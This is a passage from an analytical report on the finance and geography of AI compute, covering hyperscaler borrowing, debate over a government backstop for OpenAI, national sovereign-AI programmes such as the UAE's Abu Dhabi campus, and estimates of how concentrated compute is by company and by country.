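The larger problem has been weak demand. Officials announced more than 500 projects under the western programme, but builders had completed only 150 by the end of 2024. Local publications have since reported that about 80% of the new capacity stands idle. In the city of Zhengzhou, operators gave away computing vouchers to attract users. Because state banks financed these projects, builders did not have to find willing investors, who might have asked earlier who would use the machines. The central government now bans small,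 locally funded sites, sets minimum levels of use and requires committed buyers before construction starts.

### Whether private finance can last

In the United States, companies and their lenders carry that risk. The four hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Alphabet's free cash flow for the quarter was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and the cost of stocking TPUs for sale, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon's free cash flow over 12 months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Investors' reactions were mixed. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in one day, the worst in its history, while Microsoft's rose, as Chittum recounts. Slower growth in Google's search business was a large part of the reason Alphabet's shares fell.

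The companies increasingly borrow to fill the gap. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry borrows more than the British government. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* points out that the American tax system encourages this borrowing, because companies can deduct interest from taxable profits but not dividends.

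OpenAI has found it harder to raise money than it hoped. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. The new round still values the company at $1.25 trillion, 47% more than in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion.

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It put the debts and other commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at more than $4 trillion. This is the amount they have promised to pay, not an estimate of losses (Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Much of it consists of leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. Nvidia also guarantees commitments by other companies in the supply chain, and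 some private lenders have become choosier about data-centre deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

Revenue is growing fast too. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, and revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose by 48%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says its cloud division can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

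Cloud revenue is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it is money that AI developers raised from investors. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion, and OpenAI spends much of what it raises on chips and cloud services. Developers' revenue from their own customers is better evidence. OpenAI's revenue is nearly $70 billion a year, more than the roughly $50 billion it has committed to compute for 2026. But by January it had also promised to spend almost $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. To match that average, its revenue would have to rise to at least two and a half times its current level.

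The hyperscalers can probably last longest. They have profitable older businesses, and most of their negative cash flow comes from building, which they could partly cut back. Developers and project companies have less flexibility because they owe rent and interest whether or not they have customers.

### How an implied backstop could arise

A backstop is a government promise, open or implied, to cover losses if private borrowers fail. An implied one needs no law or contract. It exists once lenders expect a rescue and charge less interest because of it. For AI it could develop like this:

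1. Companies and project firms build up debts that they can repay only if demand for AI keeps growing.
2. The debts spread to banks, insurers and pension funds. At Stargate's site in Abilene, the developer Crusoe borrowed $7.1 billion from a group led by J.P. Morgan, on top of an earlier $2.3 billion. The lenders relied on Oracle and, through it, on OpenAI as the only tenant.
3. The government comes to see the borrowers as strategically important, because its military uses their models or because it fears falling behind China.
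4. A large borrower runs out of money. Officials decide that a rescue would cost less than a financial crisis and the loss of the technology, and lenders to similar companies expect the same treatment next time.

The first two steps have largely happened. In 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion of nearly a gigawatt at Abilene after OpenAI's forecasts changed. Nobody needed a rescue, but the episode showed how many companies' plans depended on one tenant's forecast. The Bank of England says investors who lost money on AI shares might have to sell government bonds, which would spread the trouble to borrowers outside AI.

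The fourth step became a public dispute in November 2025. Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". According to Storyboard18, she said a federal guarantee would cut borrowing costs and let a company borrow more against its own capital.

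A loan guarantee could have a large effect. If lenders would finance 60% of a $38 billion site without a guarantee and 80% with one, the developer's own share would fall from $15.2 billion to $7.6 billion, so the same capital would pay for two sites. If the guarantee also lowered the interest rate by one percentage point, the developer would save about $300 million a year on each site.

Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and said that if one of America's at least five frontier developers failed, others would take its place (Newsio, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres.

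Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) noted that OpenAI was still asking for other help. Nine days before Friar's remark, Lehane's letter had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. Altman called this "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI (Business Day (2025)). He was right, but the credit might be worth more. Its rate is 35%, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), which would be up to $13 billion on a $38 billion site. Taxpayers bear the cost of a tax credit every time it is used, whereas a guarantee costs them money only if the borrower defaults.

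In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that OpenAI may be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials will have no choice but to step in. Her evidence is mixed. She wrote that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees that could support its data centres, but Lehane's letter requested them for manufacturers of transformers and other parts. An earlier OpenAI letter, from March 2025, does support her, because it asked for loans and tax credits for companies "building AI infrastructure". The White House never answered her questions about a backstop, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

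Sacks's reply is convincing if one developer fails because of its own mistakes. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, likewise argues that nothing in the tech industry is too big to fail and that failure is normal there. Both arguments are less convincing if demand for AI falls short across the whole industry, because the surviving companies would be short of cash too. Even then, a government would not have to save the shareholders. The data centres would still work after a bankruptcy, and a new owner could buy them cheaply and keep the models running. Lenders are more likely than developers to get help, since their failure could cause losses for people who never invested in AI.

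### Public money and its conditions

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments should not spend scarce public funds on a lucrative industry, whether through tax cuts, energy subsidies or other payments, partly because subsidies achieve little. About 80% of a data centre's capital cost is computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change where a company builds. Customer demand matters far more. In their model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5%, while losing state tax incentives lowers it by about 3.4%. They would prefer governments to shorten the wait for permits and power.

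Tax relief also gives up some tax revenue, which is part of what a country gains by hosting data centres. A government might object that its territory is unattractive without help, or that the industry won't stay lucrative. But if data centres stop making money, a subsidy will put taxpayers' money into a failing business.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts that states will support AI companies and wants governments to bargain for something in return. A company that receives public compute, energy infrastructure or defence contracts might give universities cheap computing time, open its models to safety testing or share some of its revenue. Good Jobs First suggests simpler conditions for tax breaks: a cap on the total, an end date and full disclosure. Fourteen of the US states that exempt data centres from tax still do not publish complete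 yearly figures for the revenue they lose.

Kalash also wants governments to rule out automatic rescues in advance. Such a promise is weak on its own, because lenders know ministers can break it in a crisis. His more practical proposals would make the promise easier to keep. A company could agree to continue services that public bodies rely on if it becomes insolvent. It could also deposit its safety documents and other essential materials with a third party. Officials could then let the company fail without losing the systems they need.

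## National AI programmes outside the United States and China

Most governments have no frontier developer of their own to bargain with. Many have started national programmes to make up for this, usually under the name of sovereign AI. The term refers to a state's ability to build, run or govern the AI it relies on without permission from another state or a company. No country has this ability in full, since even the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore prefers to speak of "partial sovereignty", in which a country controls some layers of the technology and imports the rest.

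### Six layers of control

Which layers of an AI system a country controls depends on where the machines are, who owns them, whose laws apply to them, who made the chips, who trained the model and who can switch the system off. A government that rents Claude from an Amazon data centre in its own capital has the machines on its soil but controls little else. If it ran Meta's open-weight Llama model on Nvidia chips in a state-owned building, it would still depend on American companies for the chips and the model, but neither company could easily switch the system off.

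The United Arab Emirates controls only some parts of its largest AI project, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus will be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1 of new* (2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts should open in 2026.

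| Question | Answer for the Abu Dhabi campus |
|---|---|
| Where do the machines stand? | In the UAE |
| Who owns and runs the site? | G42 is building it and will operate it with American companies |
| Who made the chips? | Nvidia supplies them, with American permission |
| Whose law reaches them? | Emirati law and American export rules |
| Who trained the models? | Mainly American developers such as OpenAI, though the UAE has its own open-weight models, called Falcon |
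| Who can switch them off? | The UAE can close the site; American developers or their government can withdraw the models |

The two governments have also reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so the UAE can't freely choose who uses the machines on its territory.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved the UAE into a group of countries that get favourable treatment. Most companies there still need a licence for advanced chips, but Emirati government agencies, eight American companies, G42 and the cloud company Core42 do not, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. The approval for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on April 6, 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce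 Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. To keep it, they must become American companies or apply again. Nobody has explained what becoming an American company would involve, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). If the approval lapsed, the installed chips would probably keep running, but G42 could not count on new ones.

The UAE secured its access partly by agreeing to cut AI ties with China and to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, as The Straits Times and Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* report. The UAE also has some bargaining power. Emirati funds own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though no Gulf investor holds as much as 5% of Anthropic. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies while seeking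 new money in the region, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

Keeping machines at home has its own risks. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September Amazon said it could not restore customer data stored only in one of its Emirati zones. Officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus across the country and may put parts of it underground. A state can also keep a backup abroad under its own law, as Estonia has done since 2019. It stores copies of its main government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval.

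### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an index of national AI programmes in April 2026 and updated it in August. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* limits the index to projects with government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. The updated index lists 185 projects, of which 59% concern infrastructure, 32% models and 9% data.

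Sovereign AI projects are under way in 67 countries, but 40% of those countries back only one, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The number of projects a country has is a poor guide to its computing power. A €25 million addition to a French supercomputer, with 112 AMD chips, counts as one project, as does a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs.

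The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment the index records, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. The UAE hosts American companies to get close to the frontier of American AI. Japan instead pays for selected domestic models and computing capacity as a fallback, while its companies stay in global supply chains, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

The sums CNAS calls "disclosed investment" combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and completed spending, because governments often don't distinguish between them. They leave out unpublished budgets. South Korea's government, for example, has not said how much it contributed to SK Telecom's A.X K1 model. A published budget may also pay for much more than computing hardware. At $40,000 each, the 4,000 GPUs in Abu Dhabi's government cloud would cost about $160 million, less than 5% of the project's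 budget. The lead of the UAE and Japan is so large that it is probably real, but the exact shares could change a lot if some plans were not carried out.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies take part in about half of all these projects. Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects naming no foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in August, but this may overstate their independence, since some have not yet announced a chip supplier.

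Governments also rely on foreign models. Developers of 25 of about 63 model projects name the existing model they started from, and 14 of those projects used Meta's Llama. Models from Mistral of France, Google and Alibaba were the next most common. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries. Developers fine-tune such models, training them further on local data so that they handle a national language or a particular field better.

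Another 21 projects train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All of these models are far behind the frontier. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200s, or no more than 2.7 million chip-hours. Grok 4 took an estimated 400 million or so chip-hours on H100s, which have the same peak speed. Weaker models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, and the fine-tuned model now translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

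### Running models without training them

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most governments can run and govern AI on their own terms, but that none outside the United States and China is on course to train frontier models independently. They recommend spending on four things:

- Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive public work.
- Legal authority over national data and the power to audit AI systems, which costs little beyond lawyers and officials.
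- Fine-tuned models for national languages and needs, at less than $10 million each.
- Staff who can test and operate AI systems, at tens of millions of dollars a year.

The machines are the most expensive item, but they are affordable. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, 64 chips would cost $1.6 million to $2.6 million. A ministry would need many such sets if thousands of officials used the model at once, so Woodward and Rogoyski estimate a cost in the tens or hundreds of millions for a whole government.

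Some public services need much less compute. Portugal's government offers a chatbot from a large technology company that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative built at the University of Lisbon. It searches the government's website for relevant pages and passes them to a small open model, which writes the answer. The whole system runs on one machine with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, which consumer GPUs can provide.

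Branco and colleagues compared the small models with the commercial service using 146 questions they wrote and a wordier version of each. The website had no answer to 21 of the 146, including a request for a codfish recipe, so a good chatbot should have declined them. They report that the small models performed about as well as the commercial service. They wrote the test themselves, and the task is narrow, but governments have many narrow tasks like it.

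Britain follows much of this approach. It has its own research supercomputers and a respected institute for testing AI models, and a group of British firms is training an open-weight national model. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts, 1/200 of the capacity of a one-gigawatt site. When Anthropic withdrew its two best models in June 2026, British users lost access along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic, because buying machines cannot guarantee access to an American company's best model.

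*Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, reaches a similar view. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government lists its dependencies layer by layer, fixes those it can afford to fix, spreads the others among several suppliers and insists on common technical standards so that it can switch between them. Woodward and Rogoyski use the same phrase but put more weight on having a system that still works if every supplier refuses service. Tanner and colleagues worry more about governments overspending on local systems that few people use. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both think tanks and would gain if governments kept buying from abroad. Brookings says donations don't influence its findings.

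Interdependence protects a country only if its suppliers need something from it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, suggests minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or a large market. It also warns that a country may be able to threaten to withhold these only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere. Portugal and Ghana have much less to withhold than the Netherlands, which has ASML. Stored copies of open-weight models protect countries with so little leverage more dependably than bargaining with suppliers does.

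### A usable model for Brazil or Mexico

Some governments may want to train their own model even if it is not at the frontier. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a model good enough for education, legal work and public administration for $8 million to $14 million with H100s, or $19 million to $32 million with older A100s. The paper uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, as a guide. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than 1% of the estimate for Grok 4.

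They calculate the number of chips like this:

chips = operations ÷ (training time in seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation)

The calculation uses an assumed H100 speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and an assumed utilisation of 55.2%. The formula gives about 350 chips for a 90-day run and 210 for a 150-day run. Each chip costs $33,000, plus 30% for the rest of the server, so the hardware costs about $15 million for the shorter run and $9 million for the longer one, close to the published totals. Electricity adds only about $0.1 million. A government that can accept a longer run can therefore buy a smaller cluster.

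The estimate is low. It assumes 55% utilisation, which is optimistic. At 35%, within the range Denain and Wu apply to two Chinese developers, the cost would be $14 million to $24 million. The estimate also seems to omit Brazil's 16% import duty, since the totals for Brazil and Mexico are almost identical and Mexico charges no duty. Including it would raise Brazil's cost to between $10 million and $16 million.

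Malagon and colleagues also count only hardware and electricity, leaving out staff, data and failed runs. Experiments would not necessarily require more chips, because the government would own the cluster and could use it for longer. If the final run took 12% to 23% of all the computing, as it did at the two Chinese developers, a cluster that needs 90 days for the final run would be busy for one to two years. Even after paying for a good team and several failed runs, the project would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, which Brazil and Mexico can afford.

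The conclusion that export controls are no obstacle was based on the assumption that each country could import up to 50,000 GPUs, which is out of date for Brazil. The American licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Brazil took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An American cloud company could therefore fill a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while the Brazilian government might need one for a few hundred chips. Mexico is not on the list of countries covered by the requirement.

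### Sharing one project

Countries that can't afford frontier training alone could pay for it together. Europe already shares supercomputers through EuroHPC and plans larger gigafactories. Belfield proposes going further, with a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. In a pilot, the partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one model, then decide whether to pay for a larger one. If the project went well, private developers could join until most of the largest training runs took place within the partnership.

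Belfield takes the idea of step-by-step investment from CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members approved each larger particle accelerator separately. But CERN does pure research, and rival states can take part without much danger, whereas a frontier model has military uses and a spy could copy its weights.

He therefore considers the F-35 fighter programme a better comparison. The United States leads it, and allies join at one of three levels. Those that pay more get earlier access, more of the technology and better chances to win contracts. The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

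Airbus, which Belfield mentions as a European example, suggests that a joint project can succeed without controlling its whole supply chain. France, Germany and Spain built a company that competes with Boeing, yet many of its aircraft use engines from a joint venture between France's Safran and America's GE. Airbus also has to win customers. A joint AI developer that had to sell its models would too, but those customers could buy the best American models instead.

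Whether allies would gain any control depends on who holds the chips, the weights and the final decision.

| Arrangement | Chips | Weights | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership, remote access | In the United States | Stay with the project | US government |
| Belfield's partnership, shared weights | In the United States for training | Licensed bodies in member states also hold copies | US government |
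| Allied project without the United States | In member states | Members hold them | Members, if they can get the chips |

Belfield considers voting by the members but expects the US government to make the decisions, because it would not accept being outvoted. Allies could object or leave. This weakens his argument that a joint project would be safer and harder to misuse because several governments would have to be more or less on board. If an ally's only real power is to leave, using it would mean losing access and most of what the ally had paid. Licensed copies of the weights would help, since members could keep running the current model on their own machines, though they would still depend on the project for the next one.

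American allies could threaten to build frontier AI without the United States. Together they have ASML's machines, Asian chip factories, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield calls this a second-best option, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. The allies would also need a chip designer to replace Nvidia, or American permission to buy Nvidia's chips. Stanford FSI adds that they would have to agree on common standards and buy together, while Washington could offer individual allies better terms to stay out.

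### Duplication and the Galileo precedent

Critics of national programmes object that dozens of governments are paying for similar data centres and models. This looks especially wasteful when anyone can download open-weight models for almost nothing. A country that trains its own, weaker model gains experience and control over the training data, but its citizens may get worse service.

Governments have knowingly paid for duplicate systems before. The United States made the civilian signal of its GPS satellites less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Worried by this, Europe built Galileo, and Russia and China paid for their own systems. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies never fully trust a promise of access. They think the problem is worse for AI because the models belong to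 private companies, which also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

Galileo is a good precedent for a fallback but a poor one for frontier training. A satellite signal accurate enough to guide a ship stays accurate enough when GPS improves, and a stored model stays good enough for routine work, but a frontier cluster needs constant replacement. The tens of billions of dollars that paid for three satellite systems would pay for only one or two large AI sites at $38 billion per gigawatt. CNAS recommends that the United States make access to its AI more predictable to reduce the demand for duplicate systems. That would probably dissuade some governments from trying to train their own frontier models, but a cautious government would still want a model it could run on its own machines.

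## How concentrated compute is

A country's share of the world's AI compute can mean the share of chips its companies own, the share its companies use, the share on its territory, or the share whose owners are subject to its law. These measures can give four different figures for the same chips.

The Stargate UAE cluster is in Abu Dhabi, but its main user will be OpenAI. It is subject to both Emirati law and American export rules. The owner is less clear, because G42 is building the site but Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner.

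Even inside one country, it can be unclear which company has the compute. In 2025 the same list recorded a plan for Oracle to lease the Abilene cluster to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Under that plan, the chips would be Oracle's if counted by owner and OpenAI's if counted by user.

### A survey of 500 supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The researchers included a system if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to AI and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputer. They found the systems through company announcements, automated web searches, the TOP500 list and Epoch AI's records of notable models.

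Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the survey in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed owners. The leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company systems. By March 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus.

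About 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The share a country hosts is easy to confuse with the share it owns. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a web summary of the study, gives 75% for the United States on both measures.

The survey covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage varies by company. It includes 43% of Meta's computing power, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's cloud division's and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. A single site can also greatly affect the totals. Colossus had 200,000 chips as fast as the H100, nearly a quarter of the 850,000 H100-equivalents the survey found in the United States.

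The growth of the private share is probably real despite these gaps. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the survey is more likely to understate the private share than to overstate it. National programmes also do not necessarily lead to public ownership. Nvidia classed 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 as "sovereign AI", but companies own many of these projects, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

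### Why estimates of China's share disagree

Chip sales allow a more complete count than a survey of known sites. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices. It then divides them among buyers using analysts' estimates, company filings and capital spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a third of the share that Pilz and colleagues found.

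The difference between owning and hosting chips explains little of this gap, because most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. The unit of measurement explains more. The 15% is based on 16-bit operations, while the chip-sales estimate is in H100-equivalents, which are based on faster 8-bit operations where a chip supports them. Pilz and colleagues also give some totals in H100-equivalents: 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. On those figures, China's share of their sample is at most 11%.

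Smuggling accounts for much of the rest. The 5% figure excludes chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to about 9%. Timing also contributes, because American companies bought chips faster than Chinese companies did during 2025.

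In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of where chips end up, based on customs records and domestic production data. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The American share of each year's new compute rose from 60% to 63% in 2022 through 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the chips by number, but many of them were slow.

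Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk has since revised its model. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's supply, but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, because the rented chips are in larger clusters. The American licensing rule of November 2026 covers these rentals.

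| What the estimate counts | Date | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance of surveyed systems in China | March 2025 | 15% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, with the median estimate of smuggled chips | End of 2025 | About 9% |
| Chips delivered to China or made there since 2022 | Mid-2026 | About 10% |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use, including rentals abroad | April 2026 | About an eighth |

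The best single estimate is that about 10% of the world's compute is in China, though the share could be several percentage points higher if smuggling is near the top of Epoch AI's range. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because little information is public. Measured in gigawatts, China's share is about 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's data on owners.

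American law affects access to AI chips well beyond American territory. By the end of 2025, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and its own production, including about 400,000 from Nvidia. Chinese-made chips therefore accounted for at most about 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the world total of 20 million. American companies designed nearly all the rest, so American export rules can affect almost anyone who wants more chips.

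### How much the leading developers use

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, and that the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together used about 15%. In September Epoch AI published separate figures for each developer.

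| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's working compute if 16 million were running, but 51% if only 12 million were, so the share is likely, but not certain, to be less than half. The total also excludes the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's figure by as much as a quarter, but OpenAI can't redirect them to research, and since April 2026 it no longer receives a share of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*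 (2026).

Much of the remaining compute goes to ordinary commercial work. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to choose which ads and posts to show people. Other companies run open-weight models or train systems for images, biology and robotics.

The leaders' share could grow quickly. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which two developers start with 20% of the total between them and keep growing a third faster than everyone together:

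share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The two developers would have 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. Epoch AI rounds the last figure to about 80%. The assumed starting share is close to the actual one, since OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025.

To follow this path, the two developers would need a larger share of the new chips each year. When the world's compute triples, new chips add twice the existing total, and when the developers' compute quadruples, they add three times what they had. Their share of the new chips must therefore be 1.5 times their share of the existing ones, which is 30% in the first year and 95% in the fifth. In the sixth year, they would need more chips than the whole industry makes.

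The two developers would probably reach this limit before the fifth year. Google and Meta would have to give up chips they want for their own products and laboratories, and Chinese companies would have to sell theirs abroad. The limit would come sooner if the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales. If the two developers still quadrupled theirs each year, they would need 40% of the new chips in the first year and slightly more than all of them in the third.

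The developers' growth would then have to slow to the industry's pace, unless AI capital spending more than doubled every year. Their growth could slow sooner if investors stopped funding them or customers moved to Google's models or cheap open-weight ones. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how few years of unequal growth would concentrate most compute in two companies.

### A concentration index for the owners

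Competition authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than a market with the same number of firms of equal size.

The table applies the index to chip ownership at the end of 2025. It uses Epoch AI's data for the largest owners, rounded, and a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

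| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 million | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% | 8 |

The seven owners contribute about 1,250 points to the index, and the remaining 22% adds little. Even if all Chinese owners were one company and everyone else held chips in blocks as large as CoreWeave's, the index would be only about 1,400.

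The American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. By this standard, ownership of AI compute is moderately concentrated. Under the earlier guidelines, which started the moderate range at 1,500, it would have counted as unconcentrated. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners in the table held 63% of the total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

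These shares are uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 5% (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). An error of that size would move the index by roughly 100 points, which is not enough to change the category.

The choice of market matters much more. If the market is only the five developers in the earlier table, the index is about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. But any five-firm market scores at least 2,000, so most of that result comes from excluding everyone else. If the market is all the world's working compute, those five contribute only about 330 to 580 points to the index.

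A start-up that wants to rent chips has fewer suppliers to choose from than the table suggests, because Meta has no cloud business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. The index is therefore at least about 1,500, however the three companies divide that 67%. The spending figures cover ordinary computing as well as AI.

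Compute is far more concentrated by country than by company. If the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is calculated with countries in place of firms, the 72% of compute that has gone to the United States contributes nearly 5,200 points alone.

### What the index leaves out

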